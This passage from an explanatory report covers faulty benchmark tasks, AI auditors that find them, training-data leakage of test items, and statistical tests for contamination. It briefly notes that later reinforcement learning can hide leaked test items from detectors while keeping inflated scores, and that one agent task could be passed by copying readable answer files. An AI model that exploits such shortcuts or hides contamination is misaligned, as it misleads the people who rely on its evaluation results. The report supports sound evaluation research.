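Wang and colleagues manually checked 56 of the major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly with 91%.

Terminal-Bench 2 provided a more independent test, because its maintainers had proposed fixes for 22 tasks without seeing the audit. The fixes to four tasks dealt with matters such as memory limits, and the other 18 tasks contained 21 separate faults. In trajectory mode, the auditor made 24 findings, 14 of which identified the same root cause as the maintainers. By this strict count, its recall was 66.7% (14 of 21) and its precision was 58.3% (14 of 24). Counting partial matches raises recall to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

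Wang and colleagues argue that 58.3% is a lower bound because the maintainers' list was incomplete. The auditor had flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers left alone. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven of these tasks and judged eight correct and one partly correct. The maintainers quite plausibly missed some faults. But Wang and colleagues were judging their own tool, and the findings they reviewed were on other tasks, so their review doesn't settle whether the ten unmatched findings were correct. Even if all eight are counted as correct, the auditor's total is 22 correct findings out of 35, or 63%.

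False alarms make the 25.7% too high and missed faults make it too low. If 73% of the flagged tasks are really faulty and the audit catches two-thirds of all faulty tasks, the true rate is

25.7% × 0.73 / 0.667 ≈ 28%

This calculation is rough because the two corrections come from different benchmarks and different modes. But it shows that the overall rate could be about right even if a quarter of the flags are wrong, so an accurate overall rate wouldn't justify deleting every flagged task.

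The static audit probably undercounts faulty tasks in coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, it reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in another 36, while OpenAI's partial review found 82 faulty tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, it reported major issues in 85 tasks, compared with the 200 that OpenAI's mixed human and AI review counted as broken. Different definitions of "major" may explain some of the gap.

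Records of agents' attempts help AI auditors find issues that they miss when they see only the task. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with these records (trajectory mode) and without them (static mode), the static audit caught only about half of the major issues that trajectory mode found. On most of these benchmarks, the agent had passed many of the tasks flagged in trajectory mode, so those flags can't be put down to an auditor seeing an agent fail and being too quick to blame the task.

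### BenchGuard and other AI auditors

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an auditor that does less exploring. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings into a single prompt and asks a model to find contradictions between them. *AgentSuite* presents another auditor that looks for mismatches between a task's parts.

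BenchGuard found a mismatch between the instructions and the grader in one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instructions require a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grader checks for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times. The creators later confirmed this fault and 11 others.

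BenchGuard's own audit found those 12 faults, so they can't show how many it misses. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model exactly identified 13 of them (54.2%). Together, five models identified 20 (83.3%) for less than $15.

Using five models also meant more to read, since together they produced 383 findings, including repeats. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to go through the 272 that didn't match an expert's revision, and found five more tasks with strong signs of a fault.

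| Benchmark | Auditor, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Known issues found | Strict precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIXBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 15 of 24 | 50.0% |
| BIXBench | BenchGuard | 13 of 24 | 38.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 10 of 12 | 40.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 10 of 12 | not given |

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison. A difference of two issues is too small to show that their tool finds more, though the tool seems to produce fewer irrelevant findings on BIXBench. Adding a second model to BenchGuard may well help more than changing tools, because the models found partly different sets of faults.

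People and models also missed different things on BIXBench. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts' revision didn't fix it. Tu and colleagues suspect that whoever wrote the program knew why the samples had to be dropped and forgot that others wouldn't. None of the models, however, noticed that the phrase "frequency ratio" in another task was ambiguous.

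A simple prompt can find faults too. The LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken* used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tests in Terminal-Bench 2 cover each task. The model gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The post counts two of these as false alarms and leaves three undecided for lack of expertise, so ten remain. The benchmark's developers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. The post isn't a disinterested test, because its author was a fellow at Fulcrum, a company whose software performs such audits.

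The task with the lowest rating, fix-git, requires an agent to recover lost changes to a website. Updated copies of the files were in a folder the agent could read, so it could pass by copying them. The maintainers later fixed this, but Auto Benchmark Audit had missed it, even when it used a newer Claude model and records of agents' attempts. A narrow question about the tests may have worked better here than a general search for faults.

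AI auditors score higher when they get credit for flagging a faulty task even if they misidentify the fault. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests AI agents on faults that benchmark developers had acknowledged in later versions. An agent based on GPT-5.4 identified the right fault in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success would have overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. A developer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may change a sound part of the task and leave the fault in place. Giving agents more tools didn't always help. When GPT-5.4 could run the benchmark's grading software, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code.

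An AI auditor's accuracy also depends on the kind of fault. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o1 flagged invalid problems with 98% precision, according to Truong and colleagues. But it reviewed only 100 problems, about 30 of them invalid, and nearly all of the invalid ones had grading faults like the one with $7.00. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) covers the harder case of maths problems translated into the proof language Lean. Two AI models caught most of the faulty translations but also flagged many sound ones. They did best when the text and the code visibly disagreed, and worst when they had to judge whether the code preserved the problem's meaning.

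### Combining statistics, AI review and human judgment

Each method makes up for some of the others' weaknesses:

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response statistics | Wrong keys and graders that penalise strong models | Items that every model passes or fails, and faults that affect strong and weak models alike |
| AI review | Contradictions between instructions, reference solution and tests | Faults that appear only when the task runs, specialist conventions, and mistakes the auditor shares with the tested models |
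| Human review | Disputed facts and specialist conventions | Assumptions that the reviewer shares with the task's writer, and whatever there is no time to read |

A sensible order of work would be:

1. Run the checks that need no judgment, such as looking for missing files and duplicate options, running the reference solution, and running an agent that does nothing.
2. Collect results from many different models, and keep their actual answers as well as the right-or-wrong marks.
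3. Sort the items by one or two of the statistics. List separately the items that every model failed, and put those with the same answer from every model first.
4. Have at least two AI models from different developers review the items, with records of agents' attempts where these exist. Require a specific cause and the evidence for it.
5. Give human experts the items that both the statistics and the AI reviewers flagged, then those that only one of them flagged. The experts should form their own opinion before they read the AI's.
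6. Have the experts also review a random sample of the items that nothing flagged.

Only the last step can reveal a wrong answer key when every model gives the same wrong answer. No correlation can be computed for such an item because every model is marked correct, and an AI auditor that makes the same mistake will approve it.

Suppose the filters flag 400 items in a benchmark of 5,000, and experts confirm faults in 300 of them, or 6% of the benchmark. The experts then read a random sample of 200 of the other 4,600 items and find four faulty ones. At that 2% rate, the filters missed about 92 faulty items, which raises the benchmark's estimated error rate to 7.8%. Because the sample contained only four faults, the number of missed faulty items could be from about 25 to 230. A larger sample would narrow this range.

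Leakage can also hide wrong answer keys. If the strongest models have memorised an incorrect answer from the benchmark, they will match the key while weaker models miss it. The item-total correlation will then be positive, as it would be for a sound and difficult question.

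## Looking for test items in training data and in a model's memory

Auditors can check for leaked test items by searching the training data, if it is public. If it isn't, they have to test the model for signs that it has memorized the items.

### Kinds of training leakage

A model can learn a test's answers without seeing an exact copy of the test. Angulo and colleagues classify leaks by which countermeasures fail to stop them, and one distinction is whether keeping the test private would have prevented the leak. Privacy would have prevented leaks of reworded or translated questions, since someone had to take those from the test, but not a leak of the document a question was based on, since that was already public.

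| What the model saw in training | What fails to stop it | What can work |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the question, with or without its answer | Trusting dataset labels such as "train" and "test" | Searching for shared word sequences |
| A paraphrase or translation | Searching for shared word sequences | Keeping the test private, or searching by meaning |
| A synthetic variant, with a new story around the same problem | Searching for shared word sequences | Searching by meaning, then checking that both problems have the same solution |
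| The source document | Keeping the test private | Checking which sources were public, or writing questions that combine several |
| The later outcome of an event that the question asks the model to predict | Removing the source documents, which are older than the outcome | Asking about events after the end of training |
| Many questions built on the same pattern | Writing new questions on the old pattern | Comparing scores on original and altered questions |

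A leak may contain only the question or only the answer. For example, a project's release notes can describe the change that a coding task asks for without mentioning the task.

### Searching public training data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of public text and used it to check 24 benchmarks for exact overlap. Their check works like this:

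1. Take every 50-character stretch of the question that begins at the start of a word.
2. Look up each stretch in the training text.
3. Calculate the share of stretches that appear there at least once.
4. Call the question "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between.

Here is an invented question:

*A ball falls from a height of 20 metres. How long does it take to reach the ground if we ignore air resistance?*

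It has 111 characters and gives 14 overlapping stretches. If the training text contains an exact copy, all 14 match and the question is dirty. If the copy says 45 metres instead of 20, the eight stretches that include the number no longer match. The other six do, which is 43%, so the question is suspicious. Now suppose that the training text contains this instead:

*Ignoring air resistance, how many seconds pass before a ball released 20 metres up hits the ground?*

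The answer is still about two seconds, but the longest phrase the two versions share is "air resistance". None of the 14 stretches match, so the check marks the question as clean.

Even exact copies are common. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of web text for training models, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty. Across all benchmarks, about 83% of the dirty questions in that collection appeared with the correct answer in its original form, and another 11% appeared without the answer. Newer benchmarks started out cleaner. Xu and colleagues found no dirty GPQA questions in the older collections, but they found four of 448 in a web crawl from early 2025 and nine in the next crawl. Some of these leaks come from papers and blog posts that quote a question as an example.

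False alarms made up 1% to 3% of the questions flagged as dirty, and all were very short. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

A match between a test item and a web crawl shows that the text was available to developers, but not that a particular model trained on it. Finding no match is only weak evidence that a model didn't train on the item, because developers have other sources. Xu and colleagues classed only one of the 500 SWE-bench problems they checked as dirty, but many developers train on the GitHub projects those problems come from.

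Benchmark builders can make the search easier by putting a *canary string*, a long random marker, in every file of the test. Developers can then remove any document that contains the marker. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for tests posted online. A model that can reproduce the marker was almost certainly trained on a document containing it. But the marker protects only the copies that include it, and a blogger who quotes one question or a program that rewrites questions will probably leave it out.

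Auditors can search by meaning to find paraphrases. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method to search 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. AI judges then decided which of the closest matches were "semantic duplicates". A duplicate could pose the same problem as the test item, pose a more general one, or supply the idea needed to solve it.

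A search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Overlap filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The most effective filter tested, the 50-character filter that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a hand-labelled sample. A second model rechecked the pairs it accepted, but if the two together wrongly accepted only 1% of unrelated pairs, and the errors were independent from pair to pair, a problem with 100 such pairs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one false duplicate. The figure of 76% could therefore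 be too high.

It's also debatable whether all these duplicates are leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is code that does this. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a student who had practised it wouldn't be cheating. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, the model also improved on HumanEval, a different coding test, so at least some of what it learned applied beyond MBPP.

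At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo's developers filter out benchmark text, and they have since fixed this error.

### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, outsiders found reworded test questions in the training data of Soofi S, an open German–English model. A publicly funded German consortium had released the model on 13 July with a detailed inventory of its data. The model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), explains what happened.

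One of the datasets, QA-base, contained reworded practice questions in English and German. The developers had intended to take these only from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, but people who examined the published dataset found reworded GPQA questions, including some from GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. GPQA has no training portion. All its test questions are on Hugging Face under the default label "train", and the program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it included the test questions.

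The developers had tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing odd. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in the stage that included it. During that stage, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, and its HumanEval score rose more.

Comparing Soofi S with a similar model might have raised suspicion. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has the same architecture but different training data. Soofi S originally beat it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). On MMLU's science and technology questions Soofi S led by only 1.1 points, and on MMLU-Pro it was slightly behind. But it was also far ahead on some maths tests, so a large lead on one benchmark wouldn't have proved leakage.

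By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the leak and published a corrected report. The developers rechecked all of QA-base and found that the same mistake had let in three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison, and released a corrected dataset. They had already trained the released model on the questions, so they warned against treating its scores on any of the four benchmarks as evidence of ability.

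They also now list which parts of each dataset are really for training, which addresses the cause of the leak. The other new safeguard checks the final training data for word sequences that also appear in any of the evaluation questions. It would probably have missed most of this leak, because the questions were reworded and some were in German.

The consortium says the ranking of the models didn't change. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results with private test data. That is reassuring, although Ellamind isn't independent.

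Project members argue that the case shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the leak only because the data was public. That is hard to dispute, but it also means that the leaks we know about come disproportionately from open developers. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise warn that it would be unfair to conclude from their search that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated.

### Questioning a closed model

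OpenAI began to suspect leakage from SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The description of one task doesn't explicitly ask for a setting called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, but the tests require it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. If so, this was a leak of a source document, and keeping the benchmark private wouldn't have prevented it.

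OpenAI then tested three models for memories of the benchmark: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, the procedure was:

1. GPT-5 receives the task's ID, its description, the reference solution and the tests.
2. It questions the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach depending on the replies. It can also write the opening words of the target's answer.
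3. After each turn, a judge model rates how much new information about the task the target has revealed, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each "strong" case, a second judge checks that GPT-5 didn't give too much away in its questions.
5. People review the strong examples before publication.

In the most convincing example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task and produced the gist of the issue and the complete fix, with the correct line numbers. The fix changes one symbol in the pattern that usernames must match. A programmer might guess the fix from the issue, but not from the ID alone.

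GPT-5.2 received an ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the exact fix, which stops early if either the username or the password is missing. Most of the fix follows from the hint, so the password condition is the best evidence that the model remembered it.

When given the ID and topic of a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a code comment and the lines below it word for word. OpenAI counts this as strong contamination, but the fix only deleted the comment and those lines, which were part of the old code that a model receives anyway when it attempts the task. Claude had clearly memorised some of Astropy, but this answer is weak evidence that it had memorised the fix.

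Because OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model recalled, the test shows that leakage occurred, but not how much. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Repeating the questioning on tasks written after the models' training ended would help, because any "strong" ratings that a persistent questioner still obtained would have to come from guesswork or hints.

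### Completing half a question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why training with random rewards improved the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models but not those of Meta's Llama. They suspected that Qwen's training data had included the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, so they tested the models with only the beginning of each problem.

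One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5 continued with the original question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama generated a different question about divisors.

| Share of exact completions | First 40% shown | First 60% shown | First 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
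| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Qwen completed some MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, but none of the newer problems in LiveMathBench. If it were just good at guessing how maths questions end, it should have completed some of those too. Qwen also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of the question, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

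A model can complete a passage word for word without having seen an exact copy in training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models and collected passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these passages had near-copies or shorter fragments in the remaining data, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

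A near-copy of a test question in the training data is still a leak. If a model can complete a question after seeing only the start, it may have memorized the question, or the ending may have been easy to predict. Cutting questions early helps rule out the second explanation because it leaves more text to predict, and including new questions helps by showing how often the model can guess an ending it hasn't seen.

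### Agreement with wrong answer keys

A model may answer a test item correctly because it can solve the problem or because it has memorized the answer. If the model repeatedly reproduces the answer key's errors, ability is a poor explanation for the matches.

Land and Bikel looked at this in the items that their statistical method had flagged as mislabelled. One of their six reward models, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The method itself causes some of that gap, because it flags items on which strong models reject the label. But the same selection applied to the other reward models, and none of them showed a similar gap.

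Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which could have accidentally included benchmark items. Or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to the benchmarks, for example by choosing whichever version scored best or by generating training data in the benchmarks' style. The response data are consistent with both explanations.

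A model can also match a benchmark's wrong labels without having trained on the benchmark. If an automatic judge favoured long answers when it labelled the items, a reward model with the same preference will reproduce its mistakes. Benchmarks also inherit errors from older datasets, so a model may have learned a wrong label from the original source. Some wrong answers in the key are common misconceptions. A model could match MMLU's wrong answer about imports and GDP because many people make the same mistake. Agreement is much better evidence of leakage when the error is arbitrary, such as a mistyped letter that no reasoning would lead to.

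### When a model recalls nothing

A model may have been trained on a question even if it can't reproduce it. Soofi S's training data contained reworded and translated GPQA questions, so the model might not reproduce the original English text when prompted for it. Developers may also train a model not to reproduce long passages, even though what it learned from them still affects its answers.

The result also depends on how the auditor prompts the model. Qwen2.5-Math completed far more MATH-500 problems when it was given 80% of the text than when it was given 40%, although some of the extra completions were probably guesses. OpenAI's questioner had 15 turns for each task, and a single prompt would presumably have recovered less. Tests based on the probabilities that a model assigns to each word can sometimes detect exposure to text that the model can't reproduce, but they also miss some cases.

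For these reasons, Angulo and colleagues argue that questioning a closed model can't show that its training data contained no test items. Their proposed form for reporting benchmark scores lets people enter "unknown" for contamination, which is the accurate answer for most closed models.

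## Statistical tests for leakage and what a negative result means

A model that can't recite a test question may still assign its exact wording an unusually high probability. Statistical tests look for such traces, usually by combining weak evidence from many items. The four main tests don't require the training data, but they do need the probability the model assigns to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services don't provide them.

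### Unusually high probabilities

A text that a model hasn't seen usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) used this idea in a test called Min-K%. The auditor averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens that are least likely under the model. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

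Suppose a question has ten tokens and k is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 1% and 4%, the score is about −3.9. After training on the question, the model might give them 20% and 30%, which raises the score to about −1.4.

Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text as training data when it is made up of common words.

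Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts built by the creators of Min-K% to test it. But the texts in WikiMIA that the model saw in training are older than the ones it didn't see. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes later work in which a classifier told the two groups apart without using the model, because they differ in topic and style. When researchers divided texts at random instead, tests of this kind did barely better than chance.

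Researchers usually measure such tests by their AUC, the chance that a seen text scores higher than an unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In two later comparisons, where the task was to separate whole datasets instead of single texts, Min-K% had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.79.

### A preference for the published order

The order of the items in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and a model that never saw it has no reason to favour that order over any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

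1. Divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items, for example 50 blocks of 20.
2. Compute the log probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block about 50 times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the result for the published order.
5. Test whether the differences, averaged over all blocks, are greater than zero.

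The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had never seen the file. If the published order is random, an auditor who reports leakage only when p is below 5% will wrongly flag about 5% of clean models, whereas Min-K% doesn't guarantee any false positive rate.

To see how much leakage the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the sets that appeared ten times or more, p was below one in ten billion. In further runs, the test reliably detected leakage only when a set appeared about four or more times.

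Oren and colleagues applied the test to four open models and eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of leakage. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, and they consider even this borderline because they ran so many tests. They conclude that the models probably hadn't seen most of these files more than two to ten times, which is a much weaker claim than that the models had never seen them.

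*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and reported leakage in every open model it covered except the base version of Google's Gemma. These benchmarks may have leaked more widely, but the test is valid only if their questions are in random order. If a file keeps all the questions about one passage together, even a model that has never seen the file will assign the published order a higher probability, because each question helps to predict the next. Oren and colleagues had to drop 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because models that couldn't have trained on them also assigned the published order a higher probability.

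Even with a random order, the test detects only exposure to the file itself. As Braun notes, it can't detect paraphrases, copies in another format, or items that leaked one at a time.

### Comparison with unseen items

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) builds on the observation that averaging over many items can reveal a signal too weak to classify a single one. If seen items score on average only a tenth of a standard deviation above unseen ones, then with 1,000 items of each kind, the gap between the averages is still about 2.2 times its standard error.

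The auditor needs the suspect items and a second set of the same kind that the model can't have seen. The test then has four steps:

1. Compute several signals for every item, such as its average token probability and its Min-K% score.
2. Use part of each set to find the weighting of these signals that best separates suspect items from unseen ones.
3. Apply that weighting to the remaining items.
4. Test whether the suspect items have the higher average.

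On Pythia-12B, a research model with public training data, this correctly separated training text from held-out text using 1,000 examples.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable unseen set. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) criticises the method for requiring one from the same distribution every time. If the unseen items are longer, newer or harder than the suspect ones, the averages can differ without any leakage. In a variant called *post-hoc dataset inference*, another language model creates the comparison texts by writing new endings for real texts that have been cut in two. The test then measures whether the audited model's probabilities help distinguish real endings from generated ones better than the text alone does.

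### Examples that lower the model's confidence

The fourth test, CoDeC, measures how a model's predictions on a benchmark item change when another item from the same benchmark is put in front of it. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra item shows the model the format and vocabulary, so it predicts the next item better. A model that has already learned the benchmark gains little, and the extra text can disrupt what it memorised. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the average log probability of each item's tokens with and without another item in front of it. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose average log probability falls when the other item is added.

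Most unseen datasets have a CoDeC score below 20%, though some reach 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because highly varied datasets score higher. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. Across models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%.

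Unlike the ordering test, CoDeC can detect training on altered copies. Training on fragments or reworded versions of MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score on the originals. But training on some MMLU questions also raised the score on others that the model had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because the model may only have trained on something very similar.

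### How the tests did on 25 models

The developers of these tests had mostly tried them on large, uniform collections of training text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three of them under conditions closer to a real audit, with small benchmarks and models that had gone through several stages of training. The tests gave the correct answer in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) across 25 models.

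| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc dataset inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on text from its training collection | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, on two medical exams | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, on their fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |

An answer of "uncertain" counted as incorrect. The scores in the OLMo 2 row look better than they are, because the models had trained on only one of the six sets of questions, the training portion of GSM8K. Answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, more than dataset inference or CoDeC got right. Most of post-hoc inference's 13 correct answers were also "not trained", and it detected the GSM8K training in only one of the three models.

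Dataset inference failed because of the items used for comparison. For OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues compared each benchmark's training portion with its test portion. The method correctly flagged GSM8K, but it also flagged MMLU and DROP, a reading test, at all three model sizes, although the developers hadn't trained on either. The two portions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, and the method can't distinguish such differences from exposure. It also failed to flag the MedQA questions that seven medical models had trained on, for any of the seven.

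Post-hoc inference had too little data. Because the generator was trained on only 2,000 texts, it wrote endings so unlike the real ones that a classifier could usually spot them from the text alone, with an AUC mostly around 0.88. The audited model's probabilities could therefore add almost no information. When Zarzecki and colleagues used comparison texts from a generator trained on nearly the full collections, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few benchmarks have that much text.

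CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the training and test portions of a dataset, so on the Pythia models it flagged everything and was right half the time. This criticism isn't entirely fair, since Zawalski and colleagues designed CoDeC to detect familiarity with a type of data. But checking a benchmark score for leakage requires distinguishing the two portions, because developers are normally free to train on the training portion and only training on the test portion is a leak.

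Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might have improved the results. They also tested open models from commercial companies, whose training data is undisclosed. Google's Gemma 3 had lower CoDeC scores than the others and was the only family that dataset inference didn't flag on GSM8K. They infer that Google probably didn't train it on the GSM8K training questions. But their own evidence shows that these tests can miss exposure, so that conclusion needs more support than lower CoDeC scores and a negative result from dataset inference.

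### Later training can hide a leak

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on models deliberately trained on half the questions from six benchmarks. Some methods could initially tell these questions from the other half. After further training with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and gets rewards for good answers, detection became much worse and in several cases fell to about chance, but most of the unfair gain in benchmark scores remained.

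Leaks at the end of training were even harder to find. When the final training step used benchmark questions with worked solutions, most methods did no better than chance. The models had become more confident on both the leaked questions and similar ones they hadn't seen, so the two groups looked alike.

This matters a great deal for current models because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building a reasoning model. Concealment can happen without the developer intending it.

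Other kinds of later training seem to weaken these tests less. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, found that traces of the original training text mostly survived fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences. The AUC of their test was unchanged or slightly higher for most models, and fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for one. They looked for large text collections from the first stage of training, and didn't test the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues used, so the two results are compatible.

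### Audits without token probabilities

Lau and colleagues designed their test for commercial services that return only text. It works like CoDeC, but with the model's top guess in place of the probabilities:

1. Give the model the beginning of a text and record whether its next token matches the real one.
2. Put excerpts from three similar texts in front and ask again.
3. Repeat this at 16 positions in the text, chosen from tokens that it shares, in the same order, with the added excerpts.
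4. Over all the texts, count how often the excerpts turned a wrong guess into a right one, and how often they did the opposite.

In one patent text from Pythia's training data, the added excerpts corrected 2 guesses and made 11 worse. In a patent text from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse. The score is the share of changes that were for the worse, which is 85% for the first text and 9% for the second.

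The excerpts change the guess at only about 10% of positions, so choosing positions carefully lets the test use about a third as many queries as choosing them at random. Auditing 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the test separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, about the same as CoDeC and well above Min-K% at 0.60. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, a weakness WikiMIA shares. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in topic wouldn't explain why relevant excerpts make predictions worse, which is a reasonable but incomplete answer.

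The results on leading commercial models were much less useful. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the real next token at about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets that they had very probably trained on scored close to datasets from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. This doesn't show that the models never trained on MMLU, because strong models already predict familiar kinds of text well, so the excerpts change few guesses for the test to count. The test also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, and some companies have withdrawn the feature that allows this.

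*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) instead compares the suspect model's behaviour with that of reference models trained for the purpose. This also doesn't require token probabilities, but the auditor has to train or obtain the reference models.

### How much leakage a test can detect

A test may find nothing because nothing leaked, or because it was too weak. Statisticians call the chance of detecting an effect that really exists the test's *power*. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out what this implies for leakage. Their formula uses three quantities:

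- α is the exposed fraction, the share of the benchmark's items that the model saw in training.
- m is the number of items that the auditor tests.
- e is the detector's separation, the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items.

If a fraction α of the items leaked, the average score rises by αe standard deviations. Chance moves the average of m items by about 1/√m standard deviations, so the signal is αe√m times as large as the noise. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor sets the threshold at 1.645 times the noise. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the signal has to exceed it by about another 0.84. The smallest detectable fraction is therefore

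α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

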